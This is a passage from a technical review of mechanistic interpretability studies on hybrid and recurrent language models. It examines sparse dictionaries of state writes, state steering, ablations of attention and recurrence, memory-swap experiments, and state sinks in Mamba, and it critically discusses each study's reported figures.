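where an encoder calculates the coefficients $a_i$ from the state. Young trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 entries for each head, on states from 5,000 web texts. Some entries in the main dictionary have a recognisable trigger. One fires at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another fires on parts of newly introduced names.

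Despite its name, WriteSAE learns to reconstruct the whole state and is not trained on individual writes. Training therefore doesn't show whether its entries can replace writes, so Young tested this separately.

### The replacement test

At a token where at least one entry fires, Young takes the entry with the largest coefficient and runs the model in three ways:

1. Remove the model's own write and add $a_i v_i w_i^\top$ in its place.
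2. Remove the write and add nothing.
3. Remove the write and add a random entry with the same coefficient.

For each run, Young measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the normal run, using the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. These are the medians for one head in three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B:

| Layer | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry | Positions where the learned entry beats deletion |
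|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned entry was better than deletion at 92.4 per cent of the 4,851 positions. The average for the other heads in layer 9 was 89.3 per cent. In one head of the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the figure was 88.1 per cent.

Doing better than deletion is a modest standard, though. For a typical entry in layer 9, the replacement still changed the model's most likely next token at 40 to 42 per cent of positions, compared with 63 to 70 per cent for deletion. Deletion is also a harsh intervention, because it removes the new value when Gated DeltaNet has already erased what the state held under that key, leaving little or nothing there.

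The size of the effects is also uncertain. In layer 9, the median divergence for a learned entry is 0.40 when Young pools all positions, but below 0.001 when he calculates it separately for a selection of entries. Young does not explain this several-hundredfold difference.

It is also unclear why the replacement works. Only 316 of the main dictionary's 2,048 entries ever fired on the validation texts. Young divided them into 222 that resemble the model's writes and 94 that do not. Even in the first group, the average cosine similarity to a write was only 0.26 (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation). Yet the two groups beat deletion about equally often, at 91.4 and 89.0 per cent of positions. One entry with a similarity of 0.01 beat deletion 94 per cent of the time. When Young enlarged it to the size of the model's write, the divergence rose to 13 times that of deletion.

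Young also tested an ordinary SAE on the flattened state. He took its reconstruction of the state, reduced it to the closest rank-one matrix, and used that as the replacement. The table gives the percentage of positions where each method beat deletion:

| Architecture | WriteSAE | Ordinary SAE, reduced to rank one |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.9 | 76.3 |
| RWKV-7 | 45.3 | 47.8 |

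In Gated DeltaNet, the special dictionary made no difference. Young attributes this to a single direction that dominates the state, which both methods find. If so, any matrix that points in that direction may score well on the test, whether or not it resembles the deleted write. In RWKV-7, both methods were slightly worse than deletion.

Young attributes the differences between architectures to the rank of their writes and describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal. In Dao and Gu's formula, however, a Mamba-2 head writes $v_t k_t^\top$, which has rank one, as does Gated DeltaNet's write. The rank of the write therefore can't explain why their results differ, though the two architectures do treat the old state differently.

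### From a write to a logit

Young also derives a formula for how adding a small matrix $\varepsilon v w^\top$ to the state changes the logit of a token $T$ later in the text:

$$\Delta \ell_T \approx \varepsilon\; G\; (w \cdot q_t)\; (u_T \cdot W_O v)$$

$G$ is the share of the addition that survives until position $t$. The second factor measures how well the addition matches the query at $t$, and the third measures how much its value promotes $T$. The vector $u_T$ is the unembedding of $T$, and $W_O$ is the head's part of the output projection. (Young's printed formula omits $W_O$, but without it $v$ has too few entries to compare with $u_T$.) Adding one unit raises the logit of $T$ by 0.4 when $G$ is 0.5, the second factor is 0.4 and the third is 2.

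The derivation has four steps:

1. Because the layer's gates don't depend on its state, the difference between the states with and without the addition is $\varepsilon v w^\top M_{s+1} \cdots M_t$, where $s$ is the position of the addition and $M_j = \alpha_j(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top)$.
2. If $w$ is nearly at right angles to the later keys, the correction hardly affects the addition, and each $M_j$ does little more than multiply it by the decay $\alpha_j$.
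3. Reading the state with $q_t$ changes the head's output by $\varepsilon\,(\alpha_{s+1} \cdots \alpha_t)(w \cdot q_t)\, v$.
4. The output projection adds $W_O v$, scaled by this amount, to the residual stream. Later layers transform it before it reaches the logits, but the formula treats their effect as a change of size only and includes it in $G$.

Young reports that the formula accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in measured logit changes ($R^2 = 0.98$) "with no fitted parameters". According to the paper's appendix, however, Young fitted $G$ by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, entry and token. With so many fitted values, a close fit is weak evidence that the decays alone can predict the effect. The fit also holds only for the most likely tokens, and $R^2$ is about 0.05 for the fiftieth most likely.

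A stricter test was to choose a target token, write at one position the direction that should promote it, and compare the predicted change with the measured one. Over 2,000 trials, the measured change had the predicted sign 84.6 per cent of the time, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16. $R^2$ was −0.06, so the predictions were less accurate than predicting the average change every time.

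The formula also failed in Mamba-2 ($R^2 = -0.07$) and in layer 12 of Qwen3.5-4B (−0.05). Young concludes that architectures with other gates need their own version of $G$. But Mamba-2 has a single decay and no correction, so the second step should be exact there. Qwen3.5-4B has the same gates as the smaller model. The fourth step is a more likely cause, because later layers can change a vector's direction as well as its size.

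### Editing the state during generation

Young used the formula to make Qwen3.5-0.8B produce chosen words. For each target, he calculated the value direction that should promote it, $W_O^\top u_T$, and wrote it to the state of one head after three consecutive tokens, at three times the size of the model's own write. The model then generated 20 tokens, and Young checked whether the target appeared among them:

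| Target's rank before the edit | Appears without the edit | Appears with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Around 17,000 (frequent words) | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 or lower (rare words) | 0% | 0% |
| Words on an unrelated topic | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers 300 trials. The edit always worked for words that were already fairly plausible and never for the others, so the overall rate rose from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent. The words in the other three classes moved up the ranking by thousands of places, but not far enough to appear.

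The 300 successes come from 30 prompts with two targets each, repeated at five positions, so they are weaker evidence than 300 independent trials would be. For this class, the success rate was 66.7 per cent at both half and double the edit strength. Rates in exact thirds suggest that many trials succeeded or failed together. Young compares the edited text with unedited text, so a test with random writes of the same size is still needed to show how much of the effect depends on the direction of the write. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2 over 3,600 trials.

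These edits also provide little evidence about the dictionary, because the direction comes from the model's output weights rather than a learned entry. Young says they are, to his knowledge, the first steering of a recurrent layer's cache, although Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba and RWKV-5 through the state in 2024.

Two other experiments did use learned entries. In the first, Young deleted the writes at 150 positions where one entry fired, and the probability of the token it promotes fell by about 11 per cent. But the token typically ranked around 68,000th in the vocabulary, so the model would not have produced it anyway. Adding the entry at positions where it had not fired made no significant difference.

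In the second experiment, Young amplified entries in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B that fire at the ends of sentences, and the number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. At a higher strength the number was 13.4, while amplifying random entries at that strength raised it to 19.0. A similar attempt in layer 12 to change how often the model wrote capitalised words had no effect, because no entry there clearly distinguished names from other words.

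### Different seeds and larger models

When Young retrained WriteSAE from different random seeds, fewer than 1 per cent of entries had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The number of entries that resembled writes varied by only 4 to 12 per cent. Researchers who retrain it can therefore expect to find entries that resemble writes, but not the particular entry that fired on new names. A label for a single entry describes one trained dictionary and may not correspond to a distinct part of the language model.

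This figure isn't comparable with the 0.806 for two sets of SAEs on Pythia. Wang and colleagues compared when features fire, while Young compared their directions, and two features can fire on the same tokens but point in different directions.

The replacement test also failed in Qwen3.5-4B, the larger model that Young examined. In one head of layer 12, learned entries beat deletion at only 48 per cent of 600 positions, no better than chance. Young rules out insufficient training because the dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the 0.8-billion-parameter model. He argues that a dictionary can get better at rebuilding the state without getting better at imitating single writes, and proposes a training objective that rewards similarity to the writes.

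Young's results for DeltaNet, which has no decay, suggest that such an objective may not be enough. In one head, the few entries that resembled writes had a median similarity of 0.997, far higher than in any Qwen model. Yet learned entries in that head beat deletion at only 48.3 per cent of positions. Young's explanation is that without decay, the state reflects the whole text so far, and an entry learned from it matches the average write instead of the one it has to replace.

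## What attention and recurrence each do in hybrid models

A hybrid keeps both a KV cache and a recurrent state, so researchers can erase one and keep the other, or combine the cache from one text with the state from another. These experiments are impossible in a transformer or in Mamba.

In 2024, Dao and Gu suggested that SSM layers perform general sequence transformations, while attention layers look up earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compress the whole text into its state. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) had found that Mamba did poorly on retrieval and transformers on sparse parity, while a hybrid did well on both. Neither study examined the inside of a trained hybrid to see whether its layers divide the work this way.

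### Removing one type of layer

The simplest experiment is to remove all the attention or all the recurrence and measure how much worse the model performs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this with two small hybrids in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. They skipped whole layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and set the output of either attention or Mamba-2 to zero in Falcon-H1-0.5B, a parallel hybrid. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both benchmarks in the table.

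| Model | Removed | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 48.9 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| | 18 Gated DeltaNet layers | 25.0 | 26.8 | 268,337 |
| | 6 attention layers | 21.4 | 34.1 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 56.8 | 51.2 | 5.6 |
| | Mamba-2 in all 36 layers | 22.4 | 26.5 | 295 |
| | Attention in all 36 layers | 22.8 | 36.9 | 17.7 |

Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 need both attention and recurrence, since removing either one reduces MMLU accuracy to chance. Removing recurrence raises perplexity far more than removing attention, but the comparison is very uneven in Qwen3.5, where removing recurrence skips 18 of the 24 layers, removing attention skips only six, and each skipped layer also loses its MLP. In Falcon-H1, which gives a fairer comparison, perplexity rose 53-fold without the recurrent component, Mamba-2, and 3.2-fold without attention.

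Borobia and colleagues also removed six random layers from Qwen3.5 in each of five trials. In four of the trials, perplexity averaged 350, so most random removals did less harm than removing the six attention layers. The fifth trial removed the first layer and reached 204,370, which raised the average across all five to 41,154. The first layer is recurrent, so its loss may also account for part of the very high perplexity after removing all the recurrent layers.

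The study's results are also a reason for caution in using lenses to judge which components matter. Removing a component changed the logit lens's prediction by an amount that had almost no correlation with the resulting loss in benchmark accuracy (−0.07 in Qwen3.5 and −0.005 in Falcon-H1).

A benchmark such as MMLU requires several abilities at once, so a lower score doesn't identify which one the model lost. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested only the ability to find one sentence in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. They switched off attention heads in Jamba-Mini-1.6 and in two sizes of RecurrentGemma, a hybrid from Google. With no heads left, all three models scored zero. Giving the context and question twice, which helps pure SSMs, did not restore retrieval. They switched off RecurrentGemma's attention only while it answered, so its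 recurrent state had formed as usual while it read the prompt.

Michalak and Abreu report that Jamba retrieves almost perfectly with five of the 32 heads in each attention layer, though elsewhere they report that retrieval collapses at six. Keeping only five heads per layer lowered Jamba's MMLU score by six points, while removing all of them lowered it by about 42. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tests, the model lost only 6.6 points without any attention. This difference would make sense if attention mainly does retrieval, because MMLU depends heavily on the gather-and-aggregate heads.

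Michalak and Abreu also conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but their experiments can't show this because they removed only attention. Attention can be indispensable and still depend on recurrent layers to prepare its queries. Zeng and colleagues' result in Qwen3.5-9B suggests such a dependence, since one attention layer put far less weight on the right entry without the recurrent layers just before it.

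Designers already exploit the concentration of retrieval in a few heads. In their hybrid with ten attention heads, Bick and colleagues could also make the recurrent state eight times smaller with limited loss, which suggests that large states partly make up for missing retrieval. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to choose which heads of the transformer Qwen3-1.7B should keep full attention, and converted the others to linear attention. With a 1:7 ratio of full to linear attention, their model matched the long-context performance of an ordinary layer-by-layer hybrid with a 1:3 ratio. Both teams trained their models further after the conversion, so a few attention heads can be enough even if they did not do all the retrieval in the original models.

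### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

Afendulev and colleagues leave every layer in place and remove only what it remembers. Their method, split-prefill, takes its name from prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt before it starts to answer:

1. Run the model on a context, such as a small dictionary or the instruction "Answer only in French", and save both memories.
2. Keep both memories, only the KV cache, or only the recurrent state.
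3. Run the model on a question, starting from whatever remains, and let it answer.

The method separates the two places where a hybrid stores context, the attention cache and the recurrent state, but not what the two kinds of layer compute. Attention layers compute their cached keys and values from a residual stream that already includes the outputs of earlier recurrent layers, and the recurrent state likewise contains the results of earlier attention.

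Two of the four tasks ask for an exact item, either the value under a key or the element at a given place in a list. The other two test how the model responds. In one, the context demands one of 18 languages and the question is in English. In the other, the context describes one of 15 personas, such as a pirate, and another language model judges whether the answer is in character. Scores are percentages:

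| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both / state only / KV only | Falcon-H1-3B: both / state only / KV only |
|---|---|---|
| Value under a key | 100 / 0 / 89 | 100 / 0 / 64 |
| Element of a list | 100 / 0 / 98 | 96 / 0 / 83 |
| Language of the answer | 97 / 70 / 1 | 94 / 79 / 1 |
| Persona | 69 / 49 / 14 | 71 / 28 / 6 |

With only the recurrent state, neither model retrieved a single item in 600 trials per task. Shorter dictionaries and lists made no difference, so the state was not simply too full. The results also rule out the idea that attention serves as long-term memory and recurrence as a short-term buffer, because the context had only just ended in every trial and the state could still supply only the context's language, not its contents.

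The retrieval result held in seven further models, including Kimi-Linear-48B and Olmo-Hybrid-7B. Falcon-H1-34B found 2 per cent of list elements through its state. The state's advantage on persona and language was less consistent. In Falcon-H1-7B and Falcon-H1-34B, persona survived slightly better in the KV cache than in the state, and in Falcon-H1-34B the state's lead on language shrank to 41 per cent against 25 per cent for the KV cache. Jamba2-3B retrieved more dictionary values from the KV cache alone (77 per cent) than with both memories (59 per cent), so its recurrent state seems to have interfered with retrieval.

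The KV cache does contain the language instruction. Afendulev and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it should answer in. With only its KV cache, the model correctly named the language in English ("French") 90 per cent of the time, but in the requested language ("français") only 5 per cent of the time. With only its recurrent state, it named the language in the requested language 95 per cent of the time. This recurrent-state result may not depend on any memory of the instruction's words, because a model that is already writing French can infer the language from its own output. Falcon-H1-34B did the opposite with only its recurrent state, naming the language in English 65 per cent of the time. The test used only 20 prompts, one for each language.

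### Combining the memories of two texts

Dropping a memory puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, where one memory reflects the context and the other is as if the model had read nothing. The model might score poorly because of this mismatch, even if the remaining memory holds the information. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge the problem and address it with a second experiment, state-swap, in which both memories come from real texts.

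Suppose context A stores the value "lamp" under a key and asks for answers in French, while context B stores "river" under the same key and asks for German. The team combines the KV cache from A with the recurrent state from B and asks for the value. The model answers in German and gives the value from A. With the sources swapped, it answers in French and gives the value from B. In Qwen3.5-4B, the value followed the KV cache and the language followed the recurrent state in every trial. In Falcon-H1-3B, each did so in at least 99 per cent of trials. The other models also almost always took the value from the KV cache, but language followed the recurrent state less reliably in the larger Falcon models, in 87 to 89 per cent of trials at 7 billion parameters and 71 to 72 per cent at 34 billion.

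This is stronger evidence than split-prefill that the two memories do different jobs, because neither is empty. But it only measures which memory determines the final answer when the two conflict. If the recurrent state also weakly encoded "river", a score based on the final answer would miss it because the signal from the KV cache is much stronger.

### Recognising words that were not there

To find out what the state retains of a list, Afendulev and colleagues borrowed two tests from research on human memory. In the first, the context lists words such as "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "snore", and the question is whether the exact word "sleep" was among them. People often remember the missing word. The table shows how often each model said yes, in per cent, when the word was absent but related to the list, absent and unrelated, or present:

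| Model | State only: related / unrelated / present | KV only: related / unrelated / present |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87 / 10 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89 / 1 / 93 | 1 / 0 / 86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29 / 1 / 48 | 29 / 20 / 100 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45 / 0 / 72 | 5 / 1 / 71 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99 / 18 / 99 | 60 / 56 / 100 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72 / 0 / 100 | 32 / 11 / 86 |

The low acceptance rates for unrelated words matter most because they show that the models were not simply accepting every word. Using the state alone, the two smaller Qwen models could recognize words that fitted the list but could hardly distinguish words that had been on it from related words that had not. Falcon-H1-3B separated the two somewhat better, but this doesn't require a separate record of each word, since a word is also the closest match to itself. Using the KV cache alone, the models rarely accepted related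 words in the three cleanest cases. Falcon-H1-7B did badly with the cache, and Qwen3.5-27B accepted related words as often with the cache as with the state.

In the second test, the model must say whether "sunlight" appeared in a list that includes "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only its state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes 32 per cent of the time, compared with 18 and 5 per cent when the list contained only one of the two parts. Afendulev and colleagues infer that the state keeps the parts of words but not which parts belonged together. The effect was smaller in Qwen3.5-9B and absent in Qwen3.5-27B, where one part alone produced as many errors as both.

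### Moving a key from one story to another

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies questions that need two lookups. For example, a story says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To answer "Where is the ball?", a model must first find "Alice", which isn't in the question, and then use that name as a key to find the garden.

A probe for "Alice" couldn't show whether the model uses the name, so the team moves a residual vector from one story (the donor) into another (the recipient) and checks which answer becomes more likely. In the donor, the ball belongs to Alice, and the fact in row 14 places her in the office. The recipient asks where the pen is, and its own answer is the bedroom. Its facts are arranged so that each explanation predicts a different place:

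| What the moved vector supplies | Place it should favour in the recipient |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The key "Alice" | Garden, where the recipient puts Alice |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen, because row 14 now places Bob there |
| None of these | Hall, where Carol is, serves as the baseline |

The ball's owner has no stated location in the recipient, so the model can't reach the garden by working through the ball question again. Only the vector at the prompt's last token moves, and it enters the same layer that it came from. With $\Delta\ell$ for the change in a place's logit, the effects of the key, the position and the finished answer are

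$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \qquad \pi = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \qquad \alpha = \Delta\ell(\text{office}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

If the transplant raises garden by 1.5, kitchen by 0.8 and hall by 0.4, then $\kappa = 1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1$ and $\pi = 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. Subtracting the change for hall removes any effect that shifts every place by the same amount.

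Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at every layer of twelve models: five transformers, two parallel hybrids and five sequential hybrids. Most of these runs used three-letter codes and numbers, or friends and apartment numbers, instead of the ball story. In every model, the key's effect peaked just before one layer and fell across it, while the effect of the finished answer rose more across that layer than across any other. That layer contained attention in every model.

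Seven of the models have attention in every layer, so the finding can be tested only in the five sequential hybrids, where attention layers accounted for 88 to 96 per cent of the total rise in the answer's effect. Nemotron-H uses attention in only four of its 28 token-mixing layers, and the largest increase came at the last of these, layer 40. Just before that layer, $\kappa$ was 1.13 and $\pi$ was 0.36, so the vector carried mainly the key and a weaker pointer to the row. These effects don't always decide the answer. When key and row were separated, the key's place became the top choice among seven candidates in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent by chance.

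After the conversion, a linear probe could still read the key in 62 to 86 per cent of stories, depending on the model. In Nemotron-H, however, the key no longer shifted the model towards its own place at that depth, so a successful probe would have found information that the model no longer used.

The recurrent layers supply the key to the attention layers. In a donor run with the key "Alice", replacing the outputs of a few recurrent layers with those from a run with the key "Bob" left only 10 per cent of Alice's effect in Nemotron-H. Replacing the outputs of the same number of other recurrent layers left 72 per cent. In Granite-H, a hybrid from IBM, the figures were 8 and 99 per cent. The swap created only part of Bob's effect, 31 per cent in Nemotron-H, where swapping the other layers' outputs created nearly as much. These outputs are therefore necessary for finding Alice but not sufficient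 for finding Bob. Eight of the 32 heads in Nemotron-H's layer 40 then carried nearly all of the transplant's effect.

### Changing what recurrence remembers after the last attention layer

In many sequential hybrids, a few recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. They still have their own memory of the prompt, and Kale and colleagues tested whether they can look anything up in it. They ran the ball story twice, each time replacing the recurrent states of these layers at the last token with states from another prompt:

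| | Story being answered | First memory | Second memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is in the | garden | garden | kitchen |
| Bob is in the | kitchen | kitchen | garden |
| Carol is in the | hall | hall | hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the cup? | Where is the cup? |
| Answer | Garden | Hall | Hall |

The two memories differ only in where they put Alice and Bob. If the layers ignore their memory, the change from the first to the second should have no effect. If they copy the answer of the prompt that the memory came from, hall should gain. If they look up Alice, kitchen should gain on both garden and hall. The team measured the first of these gains as

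$$\sigma = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{garden})$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is now the difference between the two runs, and $e^\sigma$ is the factor by which the odds of kitchen against garden change. Kitchen gained in four of seven hybrids:

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Change in the odds of kitchen against garden |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.7 |
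| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | × 1.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | × 1.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | None |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | None |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | None |

In Nemotron-H-8B, swapping two places unrelated to the question changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. When the team moved the facts to different rows, the answer still followed the name more than the row, by a factor of 1.9. The layers were therefore looking up a fact by its key, as the associative memory in their equations allows.

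The effect rarely changes the model's answer, because attention has already put garden well ahead. With a lead of 4 logits, the odds are 55 to 1 in favour of garden, and dividing them by 2.7 still leaves about 20 to 1. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's update at the final token, the share of stories in which the changed memory made kitchen overtake garden as the first choice rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron-3-Nano. The layers matter little for this task in normal use, since replacing their outputs with averages lowered Nemotron-H-8B's accuracy only from 69.8 to 67.3 per cent.

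Architecture alone doesn't explain which models do this. RecurrentGemma keeps a vector state with no keys to match, so its null result is unsurprising. But NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by shrinking and retraining Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, and only the smaller model shows the effect. The type of value also matters. In Nemotron-H-8B, the lookup nearly disappeared when the values were numbers instead of places, even when each number was a single token.

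### Whether the recurrent state can retrieve

Afendulev and colleagues found essentially no retrieval through the recurrent state, while Kale and colleagues found some. Much of the conflict comes from what they counted. Afendulev and colleagues used split-prefill, which scores a trial as correct only if the model produces the exact item, so a change in the odds from 55 to 1 to 20 to 1 would count as zero. Their result therefore rules out retrieval strong enough to determine an answer, but not the influence Kale and colleagues detected, which is usually too weak to do so.

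The values also differed. Afendulev and colleagues used short, arbitrary strings, while the memory swap worked well only with places. The two teams also ran their memory experiments on different models, partly because the swap requires recurrent layers after the last attention layer. Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 have no such layers, since Qwen3.5 has attention in its final layer and Falcon-H1 has it in every layer.

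The difference between the interventions may matter most. When Afendulev and colleagues drop the KV cache, the attention layers can attend only to the question, and their unusual outputs feed into the recurrent layers above. Those layers may then retrieve the wrong information even though their memory is intact. In the memory swap, attention works normally and the recurrent layers receive an ordinary vector from the story.

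For these reasons, Kale and colleagues argue for substituting outputs rather than removing them. In their experiments on Nemotron-H-8B, setting the outputs of the last five recurrent layers to zero lowered accuracy by 19.1 points, while replacing them with averages lowered it by only 2.5. Most of the larger drop therefore came from the use of zeros. This casts doubt on the exact effect sizes reported by Borobia and colleagues and by Michalak and Abreu, because both studies set outputs to zero or skipped layers.

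Substitution can also produce combinations that no single text would create. State-swap, for example, gives the model a French context in one memory and a German one in the other. The memory swap limits this problem by comparing two substitutions that differ in a single exchange, so any disturbance common to both cancels out. Kale and colleagues also found that the final-layer vectors were not unusually far from natural ones, though they accept that this doesn't prove the inserted states were natural.

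The state-swap experiment could help settle this question with little extra work. The recurrent state comes from a context where the key has a different value, "river" in the example above. Comparing the logit of "river" with that of an unrelated word would show whether the state influenced the value at all, even though the KV cache always determined the answer.

### Learning a task from examples

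Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a language model can infer that the task is to name capitals. In transformers, this in-context learning depends partly on a few attention heads whose outputs represent the task. Researchers call the average output of such a head a function vector. To find these heads, they average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then insert that average into a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers and measure how much the right answer's logit rises.

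Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, applied this method to Hymba, a parallel hybrid with Mamba, and Zamba2, a sequential hybrid with 37 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. In both, most of the heads with the largest effects were attention heads. They then added the function vectors to prompts with no examples. On 17 datasets that draw on stored knowledge, such as capitals and currencies, the vectors from attention heads produced most of the improvement. The vectors from Mamba heads helped only slightly on their own, although in Hymba adding both sets worked better than adding the attention vectors alone.

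The function vectors worked less well on 16 datasets for tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech. Steering the Mamba heads lowered accuracy on these datasets in both hybrids. The heads that mattered for the two kinds of task also overlapped little in most models, so function vectors explain at best part of in-context learning.

Attention heads and recurrent heads are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues treat the whole Mamba part of a Hymba layer as one head, alongside 25 attention heads, while each Mamba-2 layer in Zamba2 has 64 recurrent heads. In a pure Mamba-2 model, steering single heads had little effect, perhaps because each head is too narrow to represent a task. If so, steering single heads in Zamba2 could also miss a task representation spread over many recurrent heads. Steering all the heads in a layer together partly addresses this concern, and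 when this was done, attention still had the larger effect in both hybrids.

The finding seems to conflict with the split-prefill result that instructions about how to respond survived mainly in the recurrent state, since a task shown through examples is also a kind of instruction. But the function-vector method identifies the heads that deliver the task to the last token when both memories are available, and those heads may read it from positions where recurrent layers have already assembled it. The two studies also used different models, and a model may process an explicit instruction to write in French differently from a pattern it has to infer. Running split-prefill with solved examples as the context would show which memory carries the task.

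## The state sink in Mamba-2: what a probe or a patch can establish

Interpretability researchers often look for the components that respond most strongly to something, then describe them as the circuit responsible for it. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tests that inference in Mamba and Mamba-2. It uses the state sink, an easily detected signal in which the gate that sets the step size opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the start-of-text token. The name comes from the attention sink, a similar pattern in transformers.

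### Attention sinks and state sinks

Transformers give the first token far more attention than its content seems to justify. In the largest Llama 3 model, almost 80 per cent of attention goes to the start token, according to a figure cited in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025). The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to look up puts its weight on the start token, where it changes very little. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this attention sink also keeps the representations of different tokens from mixing too much. Both the token and its position matter. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), moving the start token to sixteenth place in Llama-2-7B produced a sink there, but the first position kept its own sink.

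Mamba has no attention softmax, so a large step size at one token doesn't require a smaller one elsewhere. At a newline, a large step could clear the old state for what comes next. At the start token there is no old state to clear, so a large step can matter only by writing that token into the state more strongly.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) looked for a sink in the implicit attention matrices of Falcon-Mamba-7B instead. The weights concentrated on the first token, and more so in deeper layers. These weights differ from the step size because they also depend on the read vector and on all the decays since the token. A large weight also may not matter much, since Endy and colleagues found that blocking the first token had little effect on factual recall in Mamba.

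The choice of measure affects which units count as part of the sink. Jiang and Zhang had predicted that the units picked out by at least three of four other sink measures would overlap with their own by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was only 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance.

### Different heads with similar effects

Jiang and Zhang's probe is a threshold, unlike the linear probes used on the residual stream, which are trained classifiers. For each unit (a Mamba channel or a Mamba-2 head), they averaged the number from which the layer computes the step size, separately for start tokens, newlines, punctuation and whitespace. From each average, they subtracted the unit's average at other tokens. A unit is a start specialist if only the difference for start tokens exceeds the threshold, and a dual unit if the differences for exactly two classes do.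 Start specialists make up 29 per cent of channels in the largest Mamba they tested, but only 5 per cent of heads in the largest Mamba-2.

They silenced these units by setting their output gates to zero, and measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the start token and at newlines. A rise of 1 nat in the loss cuts the probability of the right token to about 37 per cent of what it was. In Mamba, silencing the start specialists raised the loss after the start token by 3.76 nats more than silencing random channels at 130 million parameters, and by 2.13 nats more at 2.8 billion, so the probe had found channels that affect the model's predictions.

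Mamba-2's start specialists mattered too, but so did a different set of the same size, chosen for high gate activation. The two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads in the larger model, probably because the most active gates tend to open at several kinds of token, which rules them out as specialists. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, beyond that for random heads:

| Heads silenced | 1.3 billion parameters: after start / newlines | 2.7 billion parameters: after start / newlines |
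|---|---|---|
| Start specialists | 0.81 / 1.76 | 1.70 / 6.79 |
| High-activation heads | 3.22 / 8.24 | 2.40 / 7.34 |
| Only the shared heads (11 or 13) | 1.02 / 1.21 | 1.26 / 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 / −1.29 | 0.82 / 6.58 |
| High-activation heads without the shared heads | 2.01 / 3.53 | −0.16 / 1.68 |

The few shared heads account for a disproportionate share of the effect, but in every column at least one set still has an effect without them.

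Jiang and Zhang's experiment supports the claim that the probe's set is incomplete, which is slightly weaker than their conclusion that the probe finds a circuit but not the only one. Two sets can both be necessary because they are parts of the same circuit. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), corrupting components in a clean run finds every part of a chain in which all parts are needed, but when parts can replace one another, it finds only the output. To show that the two sets are alternative circuits, researchers would have to disable each in turn and check that the model still works with the other.

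A similar gate pattern is also poor evidence of a similar function. Across the dual heads, average gate activations at start tokens and at newlines had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random sets of heads scored 0.82 to 0.86. Compared with silencing random heads, silencing the dual heads in the larger model did 1.14 nats more damage after the start token and 5.79 nats less at newlines. The newline result came from Wikipedia text. On a sample of the Pile, silencing the dual heads did 0.53 nats more damage at newlines than silencing random heads.

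### A retrieval test

Jiang and Zhang then tested whether the models could retrieve a fact hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens. The largest Mamba and the largest Mamba-2 both succeeded in all 30 trials. Both failed every trial when the start specialists were silenced, but still succeeded in every trial when one random set of the same size was silenced instead.

A trial counted as a success if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats. That threshold is lenient, but it hardly affects the result because the average loss rose from at most 0.1 to about 9.

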